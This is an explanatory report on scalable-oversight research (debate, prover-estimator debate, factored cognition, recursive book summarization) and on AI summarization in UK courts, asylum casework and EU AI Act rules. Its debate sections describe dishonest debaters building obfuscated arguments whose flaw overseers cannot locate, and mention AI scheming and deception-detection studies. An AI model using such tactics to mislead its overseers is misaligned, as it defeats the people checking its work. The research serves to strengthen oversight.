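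This only works if Bob knows, in every round, which half contains the mistake. More generally, Irving and colleagues assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also prove that in an idealized debate with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, whereas judging a single proposed answer covers only the class NP. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more.

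Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the debaters could select evidence but not invent it. The debaters were two programs that saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A third program, the judge, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels picked at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. With three pixels from each debater, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater did not have to name its false digit in advance.

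An honest debater's selection more than made up for a slanted one, which is encouraging for the asylum appeal. But that debater could see the whole image. The appellant's lawyer would need to know the file equally well, and the summarizer has no opposing summarizer unless the tribunal provides one. The summarizer also never states in advance which outcome its selection favors.

Irving and colleagues have doubts about using debate for judgments that depend on many pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of argument. One debater could summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but are unsure whether it works in general. Credibility may be a hard case, because the importance of two conflicting dates depends on everything else in the file.

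### People who see only a fragment

Both methods require people to judge small pieces without seeing the whole. The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people can do this, an approach known as *factored cognition*. It prepared short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. People who judged a claim with no supporting steps did no better than chance. With one or two levels of supporting steps, participants' evaluations distinguished true claims from false ones better than chance, because people noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought called the analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods, but the result shows that people can detect some bad arguments from fragments alone.

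Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to a longer task, summarizing whole books. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize each section of a book, then to summarize groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary remained. At each level, people trained and corrected the model by comparing a summary with the book section or shorter summaries it was based on. Collecting the same kind of feedback from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

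Wu and colleagues tested the result on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any separate step, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

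Some of these errors came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Information can also disappear without any single mistake. If small details in many chapters build up a feeling of resentment, each may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the final summary misses a major theme of the book. The same could happen to an asylum file in which several documents each give slight support to the appellant's account.

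The quality figures are out of date. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, while current models can read a whole novel at once. A tribunal could therefore avoid some of these failures by giving the model the complete file, but it would lose the intermediate summaries that make errors easier to trace.

### How errors add up over many steps

If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is therefore more likely than not to contain a mistake, even though each step is very reliable on its own. For a 90% chance that every step is right, the error rate for each step would have to fall to about 0.1%.

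Checking a sample of the steps helps little if one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion. If there is a single pivotal error among 100 steps, someone who checks 10 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 90 for a 90% chance. Random checks are better at exposing careless work, which contains many errors. If 10 of the 100 steps are wrong, 10 checks will find at least one of them 67% of the time.

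This also assumes that errors in different steps are independent. At the opposite extreme, there is a 1% chance of a shared mistake that makes all 100 steps wrong. The whole argument is then right 99% of the time, and checking any one step would reveal the problem unless the checker makes the same mistake. Correlated errors are less dangerous in a chain where every step has to hold than among separate pieces of evidence meant to confirm one another.

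Some mistakes don't affect the outcome, such as a spelling error in the asylum appellant's address. An argument can also mislead when every step is correct, as the five AI outputs in the appeal do.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which people served as both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make several correct statements that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to pick one statement to challenge, but each was true.

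They solved this by adding a question to every round, asking which final answer is better given all the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater could then attack the inference instead of a particular statement. Similarly, a tribunal could have someone who knows the file check the five outputs and then judge whether together they give a fair picture of it.

Barnes and Christiano found no solution to what they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

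Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to say which range contains a factor he would have to start factoring the number, which may take more computing power than anyone has. If he picks a range at random, her claim about it will probably be true. Alice uses the same kind of split as in the debate about primes up to 100, but Bob is much less able to find the error.

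Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust it. They worry more about ordinary arguments, and found they could construct obfuscated ones for all the physics questions they were studying. A debater defending a false answer picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater assumes the claim is true and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater will have several plausible but false assumptions to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

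Judges cannot just reject long, complicated arguments, because honest arguments are often long and complicated too. Two honest arguments in the report had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest steps, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. An expert may be right to feel 90% confident because of long experience, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

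They conclude that judges can rely on debate when the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. Robustness helps because, as the calculation with 10 wrong steps out of 100 shows, if a false conclusion requires at least 10 errors, a small sample of checks will usually find one of them.

### Prover-estimator debate

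Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. In their version, the debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for these claims.
3. Alice chooses one claim to examine and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
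4. She splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining piece directly.

Alice gets an initial reward that depends on whether Bob's first estimate favors her answer. After that, she gains only if she correctly says in which direction Bob is wrong, and she gains more the further off he is.

Suppose Alice again splits a false argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another ten-way split, it is off by about one point. Alice gains little because she can't find a serious mistake in Bob's probabilities, even though he never has to find the false claim.

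The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a positive average score if her argument is *provable* and *stable*. An argument is provable if she can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up, and stable if its conclusion is not too sensitive to the exact answers. Formally, a split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors coincide, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing when each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

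Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A 25% error rate can therefore reverse the conclusion with certainty, which gives ρ = 4. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that all have to hold has ρ = 100, because an error in one randomly located step reverses the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

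An honest prover is guaranteed a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1/256. It shrinks quickly as arguments become less stable or need more rounds.

The protection against a dishonest Alice holds without either condition. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score and requires more computation than hers, but not impossibly more. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so she may still win on some. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when each split has few claims.

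If an honest argument is correct but unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense for training an AI system. In an asylum appeal, however, rejecting a correct argument is unsafe, and so is accepting a false one. An appellant may be telling the truth even though her case depends on a single document, and a rule that discounted every such argument would count against her.

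An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main proof. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the chance of error in each answer separately.

The theorem also assumes that the final human judgment is correct. Experiments have to show how often it is, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. They see some signs that debate improved accuracy on standard datasets. Human judges might find a familiar or well-phrased argument more convincing than they should. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a design that could isolate this influence. It keeps the facts, sentence order and conclusion of each debater's turn the same and varies the style in which the debater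 connects them, so any change in verdicts must come from the style. A tribunal could test the effect of polished reasons in the same way.

### When the small steps need judgment too

Splitting a hard question can leave a smaller question that is just as hard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. That research would end in an overall assessment of whether the next system is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

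One smaller question would be how much a particular experiment reveals about the new system. Bowkis and colleagues call such questions *fuzzy*, because they lack clear criteria for a correct answer. People can still judge some fuzzy questions reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Existing scalable oversight methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question, but experts may disagree about what an experiment means.

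The asylum appeal contains both kinds of question. Anyone can check whether page 12 gives March as the date of the detention, but experienced judges could disagree about whether the discrepancy counts against the appellant. Dividing the case into 50 questions might produce 49 that are easy to settle and one that contains nearly all the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

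Training an AI system on human approval may make its remaining errors harder to see, because the system learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Even if people judge every part correctly, whoever combines the answers can still make a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. A reader who treats these papers as independent will be far too confident, even though no single paper overstates its result. This is the same mistake as counting the two dates in the asylum file five times.

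Asking an AI system to pick out the few most important papers would make them easier to combine, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a condensed version of a body of research by measuring how well a separate AI system can predict the original conclusions from it. A tribunal could adapt this test for summaries. Someone who had read only the AI's summary would answer questions about the file, including whether it contains medical evidence and which side that evidence supports. Wrong answers would show what the summary had left out or obscured.

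*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* is mainly an argument and does not measure how often decomposition fails in this way. It recommends experiments in which experts know the right answers and non-experts try to reach them with different kinds of help. Such experiments are possible in law too, at least for questions on which experts agree.

### Who chooses the parts

The methods of scalable oversight give control over the split to different participants.

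| Method | Who splits the question | Who chooses which part to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The person at first, perhaps the AI later | Nobody, since the person uses all the answers |
| Debate | The debater making the claim | The opponent |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | The prover |

Irving and colleagues see an advantage in having an AI opponent choose the questions, because an opponent as capable as the liar has a better chance of finding the one that would expose a lie than a person working without help. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated enough AI could also take over finding useful subquestions. In the asylum appeal, the AI already does much of this, because its flags and draft questions suggest which issues the judge should decide.

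How a task is divided can affect the result even when nobody chooses the division deliberately. Wu and colleagues used a random number to set where each book's sections began and ended, and changing only that number produced significantly different summaries of the same book. In the discursive dilemma, a group of honest and consistent judges can reach opposite results depending on whether it votes on the whole question or on its parts.

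An AI system can also omit the most important question when it divides up a task. Xu and colleagues, whose test of showing people two possible answers is described above, also tested decomposition. GPT-5-mini divided each question into nearly nine parts on average, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People worked on the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results.

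This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required a search, compared with people who had no help. But it made no difference when the task was to detect deception. The model had split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question that people had to answer. In a conversation about gardening, for example, its questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every part correctly without judging whether the AI was being deceptive.

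The same method lowered accuracy by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. All these figures are imprecise because the test used fewer than 200 questions from eight datasets. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgment. The model passed only 0.5% of those parts to people, so most of the improvement probably came from the model's own answers.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent the failure on deception. They had a Gemini model first state the overall objective and explain how each part was relevant to it. People could edit the answers the model filled in and had to supply the rest. The model could then split unresolved parts further or combine the answers into a final response for the person to review. Over nearly 4,000 questions, human accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. On one set of questions about bias and fairness, accuracy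 was more than 30 points higher with the help.

People with this help did slightly better overall, but as described earlier, they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They also recognized 84.9% of dangerous plans by AI agents, compared with 89.7% for people without help. The way the model divided the work may partly explain this. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. The method was supposed to direct human effort to the uncertain parts, but people mostly reviewed answers that the model was confident about. As with the other aid, these comparisons are observational.

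A tribunal can easily reduce its dependence on how the AI divides a case into smaller questions. Besides having the judge list her own points before she sees the AI's, it could end every list with the original question, whether the appellant is entitled to asylum. That would not make the answers to the smaller questions neutral, but the judge would be less likely to overlook the most important question.

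### What written steps make possible

The case for decomposition is stronger when the alternative is a judge reading 400 pages alone and reporting only her conclusion. Nobody can examine a first impression she never wrote down. If the work is split into written steps, the appellant's lawyer can dispute one of them, such as the entry that places the detention in May. Wu and colleagues mention a similar advantage of their layered summaries. A reader can trace a doubtful fact in the final summary through the layers to the original text, or replace a final summary they dislike by writing a new one from the layer below.

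When the steps are written down, a tribunal can also replace the AI's work on one or all of them and compare the results, as in the tests described earlier. To test how the case was divided, two people could split it into different sets of questions and have a different judge answer each set. If the judges agreed, that would be some evidence that the choice of questions did not determine the result. Disagreement would need more investigation, since judges often disagree even when given the same material. Such comparisons take time, but they are much easier with a record of the steps than with a single unexplained answer.

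One advantage of software over a human assistant is that a saved copy can be questioned later in the state it was in when it did the work. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano designed for AI systems, the opponent can question a copy of a debater saved when it made a particular statement. The copy has no record of how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answers to protect a later argument. A clerk who has to explain a memo six months after the decision can't forget what happened in between. If a tribunal kept the exact model, instructions and documents behind each subtask, the appellant's lawyer could ask the same system what else in the file bears on the dates, or whether it would flag them again if their order were reversed. The answers might still be wrong, and a model's explanation of its own output may not describe how it produced that output. Rerunning the task with one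 document moved or removed would be a better test, because it would show whether the output depends on that document or its position.

These benefits last only while the system works through the steps. Iterated amplification uses the written steps to train the system to answer directly. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained system may solve a problem in a completely different way from the person who split it up. They regard this as a strength, because working through every part separately can be much less efficient. A tool trained on careful, checkable steps could therefore give a court a summary produced without such steps.

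## Courts and public bodies that use AI for preparatory work

Some courts and government departments already use AI for the kinds of work in the asylum example. In England and Wales, judges can use it to summarize documents and check their drafts, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has tested AI summaries on real asylum claims. Their experience shows how people use these tools under normal work pressure, but much less about whether the tools change decisions.

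### Where judges in England and Wales draw the line

In October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the statement, AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it. The courts have already piloted AI for summarizing, transcribing, redacting, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analyzing documents and administrative work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). The pilots also examined how reliable the output was and how much checking it needed.

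*England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. A steering group must assess new tools and uses before they go ahead.

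The summary and chronology in the asylum appeal match tasks from the pilots. Flagging inconsistencies could count as document analysis, and polishing the reasons resembles writing in accessible language. Only drafting questions for the hearing has no obvious counterpart on the list.

The duty to verify applies to each output separately, so the judge in the appeal could comply fully and still get a lopsided picture of the file. The ban on displacing the assessment of evidence might cover this problem, but it is hard to apply because a judge who has read a summary can't easily tell whether it displaced part of her own assessment or merely informed it.

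The judiciary's earlier guidance may protect the appellant better. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), judges must review the evidence directly and treat AI as a secondary aid. A judge who reads the medical evidence herself will find the doctor's letter wherever the summary puts it, though the reading will take up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

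### What judges do with AI

According to New Law Journal, judges in England and Wales have two secure AI systems: a version of Microsoft Copilot and one that the court service and the Ministry of Justice developed. Birss has described four uses: finding inconsistencies in draft judgments, suggesting redactions, producing transcripts, and searching emails and files. In Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, he says he doesn't always agree with the AI but has clarified wording in his drafts because of it.

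The first two uses begin only after the judge has written a draft, so the AI has less chance to shape the judge's first view of the case. In redaction, AI can also catch a combined effect that a person might miss. Details in an anonymized judgment may be harmless individually but together reveal who someone is. Lawyers call this jigsaw identification, and judges have reported that AI found such combinations.

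Judges who use AI to summarize documents before deciding a case seldom disclose it. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, identifies *VP Evans v HMRC*, a tax case from September 2025, as the first reported decision in England and Wales in which a judge confirmed using AI. The judge had Copilot summarize the parties' documents but made every evaluative judgment personally. Such disclosure lets the losing side ask what the summary contained, but it does not show whether the summary affected the result.

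Judges in Shenzhen, China, routinely use a language model to draft their reasons in almost every type of civil case, according to a field study by Liu and Li (2024), which Sargeant summarizes. The judge makes an initial decision, the model drafts reasons for it and the judge revises them. Liu and Li warn that the model may select arguments that support the initial decision, which could reinforce a mistake that the judge might have noticed while writing. This would make first impressions harder to correct, whichever side they favored.

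### The Crown Court trial and Canada's guidelines

In June 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants will summarize documents, research precedents, manage case files and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026). The ministry promised "highly controlled" tests and said AI would play no role in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, responded by calling for checks and clear guidance.

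Identifying cases that are ready for trial could affect defendants even though it involves no judgment of guilt. It may influence who waits longest, and witnesses' memories fade during the wait. A test that measured only verdicts would miss this effect. If the ministry gave the assistants to a random selection of judges, it could compare verdicts, sentences and delays, as well as preparation time, between judges with and without them.

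Canadian courts are also revising their rules. The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, released updated AI guidelines in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts published their own (Salyzyn, *Summarize This?*, 2026). In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the Quebec framework lists prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. This gap matters if small influences add up, because a judge could obey every prohibition and still not know whether to read the file before or after the summary. That choice made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment with product reviews.

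### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's pilots come closest to the invented appeal, although they concerned the caseworkers who make the first decision on an asylum claim, not the judges who hear appeals. EIN, a source of immigration news, reports that the department ran two small pilots between May and December 2024. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 summarized the transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the other, an AI search assistant found and summarized information on applicants' home countries. Home Office researchers published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and Sargeant's review describes the design and findings.

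| Measure | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Quality of output | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | 82% of queries gave sufficient information |
| Users' confidence | 23% not fully confident in the summary | 79% confident in its accuracy |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The researchers compared caseworkers who had the tool with a comparison group. Sargeant gives no indication that they assigned the tool at random, and she describes the time figures as self-reported, so the true saving could be larger or smaller. Some users saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from.

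Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the faulty 9%, and those claims went through the ordinary process. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that specialists had approved. In ordinary use, reading every transcript in advance would cancel much of the time saved. Without that check, about one summary in eleven could reach a caseworker with a mistake or a gap. Removing the faulty summaries may also have exaggerated the time saved, if most of them came from long or confusing interviews.

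The Home Office compared decisions by having reviewers check a sample from each group under its quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in each, which is some evidence that the tools did not make decisions worse. But when an applicant's credibility is in doubt, a reviewer might accept either a grant or a refusal if it is well reasoned, so decisions could shift from one to the other without changing the proportion upheld.

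Comparing the share of claims granted would be a better test, but it would need more cases. If a summary shifted that share by as much as one of the invented steps of 0.30, the Home Office would need about 700 claims in each group to detect it reliably. The pilots had too few cases even to check whether the tools treated demographic groups differently.

When the researchers asked caseworkers about overreliance, no one interviewed about the summaries thought that a summary had influenced a decision or could do so, because it did not replace any stage of the process. The real estate agents were just as confident in denying that the asking price had affected them. The researchers acknowledge that the caseworkers' answers are self-reports and that a full rollout would need continued monitoring.

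A caseworker with both tools would read an AI summary of the applicant's story and another of conditions in the applicant's country. Judging credibility often means comparing the two. If the first summary left out the name of a police unit and the second left out a report about that unit, neither gap would look serious alone, but together they would remove the evidence that supports the claim. Piloting each tool separately cannot reveal this combined influence.

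The Open Rights Group, a campaign organization, worked with lawyers on a legal opinion about the tools. According to EIN, the opinion emphasizes that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of merely organizing the sources. In *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) describes the summarizer as an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim. Both descriptions can be true, since caseworkers can make the decision themselves and still be influenced by the text they read.

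The Home Office does not tell applicants when caseworkers use the tools on their claims, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so applicants have little chance to object. It is unclear how many claims this affects. Sargeant reports that the Home Office planned a full rollout for January 2026, but a minister said that spring, in an answer available on Parallel Parliament, that the summarizer was not yet in operational use.

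### Forty-five tools and seven public evaluations

The asylum tools have had more public scrutiny than most. Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, 27 of them already live, and found public evaluations of only seven. An evaluation of one more is in progress, and the owners of the other 37 may have tested them privately. Of the seven evaluated tools, government bodies evaluated three of their own, academics evaluated three, and a vendor commissioned the evaluation of the last.

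The evaluations rarely examine human oversight, the safeguard on which official policy depends. Developers say that 17 of the 45 tools include human review of the output and 10 do not. Whether the other 18 include it is unclear. Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that tested whether human oversight is effective or sustainable in practice. She also found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it.

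Sargeant raises the problem of combined influence directly. Evaluators usually test each tool in isolation, if they test it at all, but an error in one tool may cause harm at a later stage. For example, a transcription tool might mistranscribe a speaker with an unfamiliar accent, and the transcript could be treated as authoritative in later proceedings. If a second tool then summarized the transcript, the judge would see the mistake presented as fact, with no sign of where it came from.

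The evidence on how the public feels about AI summaries is better. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), whose work Sargeant reviews, ran two randomized survey experiments about a tribunal that hears welfare benefit appeals. Participants read a description of either the ordinary process or one with AI assistance. In the first experiment (1,186 people), AI summarized the hearing bundle, which contains the case papers. In the second (1,242 people), it recorded and summarized the hearing.

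| Opinion of the process | Ordinary process | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle: strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Bundle: agreed that the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Hearing: agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Hearing: agreed that the process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Many participants saw the AI as a shortcut that did not fit a judge's role. The two groups that read about the ordinary process differed greatly in how fair they thought it was, so the exact percentages probably depend on details of the survey. The participants were also judging a fictional tribunal, not one deciding their own case.

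People's reaction to AI assistance may depend on what they compare it with. In a Kenyan survey of 2,246 people by Flanagan and colleagues (2025), participants considered a judge's decision roughly as legitimate when an AI clerk had supplied the legal analysis as when a human clerk had. Sargeant suggests that differences in institutional trust or in wording could explain the contrast with the British results. The comparisons also differed, with the Kenyan participants comparing AI with a human assistant and the British ones comparing it with the tribunal's ordinary procedure.

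Perceived fairness matters because people may be less willing to accept decisions they consider unfair. But it is a poor guide to whether an AI summary changes outcomes, since people could object to a summary that doesn't influence the decision or trust one that does.

### Errors that people notice

By May 2026, there were 64 recorded UK cases involving poor use of language models, some with invented legal references. People who represented themselves accounted for 37 of the cases. These incidents concern documents that parties and lawyers submitted, not the courts' own preparatory work. Invented references are also the easiest problem to discover, because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. That check wouldn't reveal whether a summary influenced a judge by putting two conflicting dates on its first page.

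Public bodies have found serious errors in other preparatory work. In interviews with social workers and senior staff, Bruff and Groves (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, learned of an AI transcription tool that had invented references to suicidal thoughts. Such records can later affect court decisions. When the Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot, 22% of the staff who answered its survey had noticed it inventing something, and 43% had not. These figures measure how often people notice errors, so a careful office could report more errors than a careless one using the same tool.

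Operating records can show how widely staff use a tool, how long tasks take, which errors people catch and how many parties complain, but not how the same cases would have ended without the tool. Comparing results from before and after the tool was introduced is not enough. If the share of refused asylum claims rose in the year that caseworkers began to use summaries, the cause might be the summaries, a new policy or a change in where applicants came from. Sargeant found no study that measured whether an AI tool had changed legal outcomes for people in the justice system, so the lack of a documented change is only weak evidence that outcomes have stayed the same.

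### Backlogs and overlooked evidence

The first practical argument for these tools is that they could reduce delay. Asylum appeals in the UK took nearly 50 weeks on average when the Home Office published its evaluation in April 2025, according to EIN. For an appellant who is telling the truth, this means almost a year of uncertainty, while memories fade and witnesses become harder to reach. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI would deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost.

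If the time savings from the two asylum tools can be added together, they total an hour per claim. Over 10,000 claims, that would be 10,000 hours, or about six years of work for one full-time caseworker. The department could use the time to decide more claims or to examine difficult ones more carefully.

Saving time on single tasks does not always help the whole organization. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time its staff reported saving with Copilot made the department more productive. In an English police pilot, AI-written witness statements saved no time because of the work needed to check and correct them. Some social workers told Bruff and Groves that managers expected more of them once they had the AI. If a tribunal gave each judge more appeals because summaries were faster to produce, she would have less time to look beyond the summary in each case,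 and it could have more influence on her decision.

AI can also improve the work. Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 137 law students to complete six realistic legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Both tools made the students much more productive on five of the tasks and improved the quality of their work on at least four. The weakest students benefited most. Some students who used AI oversimplified the legal questions, and users of one tool occasionally cited cases that did not exist.

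Tired or hurried people also overlook evidence, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles showed. A fair evaluation therefore compares an AI summarizer with the caseworker or judge who would otherwise handle the claim, and counts the pages that person would skip. Rejecting an imperfect summarizer could leave more doctors' letters unread than adopting it.

A gradual rollout would let the Home Office make that comparison at little extra cost. It could randomly choose which offices get the tools first, then compare their grant rates with those of offices still waiting. It could also track how many refusals judges overturn on appeal. If the offices with AI refused more claims and judges overturned a larger share of those refusals, the tools would probably be steering decisions against applicants. If refusals stayed level and judges overturned fewer of them, caseworkers would probably be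 finding evidence they used to miss.

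## How the law treats a decision split into parts

Courts and ministries might not run such comparisons unless the law requires them to. Laws on automated decisions usually regulate a product or a decision, so their effect here depends largely on how they treat a product that does only part of the work. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has detailed rules on this. It does not apply in the UK, so from here on the asylum appeal is set in an EU country.

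### Exemptions for minor tasks

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI. An annex lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, asylum and justice. For courts, the list covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Such a system is legal, but its *provider*, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, show that it is accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must tell the people affected that it uses the system, and they can ask what part the system played in the decision.

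A listed system escapes nearly all of these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the relevant article, gives four ways to qualify. The system must be intended to do at least one of these things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
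2. Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text.
3. Detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. Perform a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, mentions indexing, searching and translating documents.

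A system that *profiles* people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behavior or reliability.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. On a generous reading, most of the five subtasks in the appeal would qualify as preparation or improvement, so a company could split one powerful assistant into five exempt tools.

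### Split systems in the Commission's draft

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. In the Commission's words, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". A module that is exempt on its own would lose its exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision.

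A procedural or preparatory part of a decision can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the case. Freshfields, a law firm, describes this as a limited exception. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

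The Commission writes that a provider cannot make a high-risk system exempt just by requiring human involvement. The tools the judge uses would therefore not be exempt merely because she alone decides the appeal.

The Commission also reads each exemption narrowly. Its example of a procedural task is a tool that scans visa files, puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The tool would not qualify if it ranked documents by merit, hid any of them, labeled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested whether the applicant was credible. Whether a preparatory task qualifies depends on its role in the process and how close it comes to the final decision. Listing the laws that apply to a type of benefit claim could qualify, but evaluating a particular claim could not.

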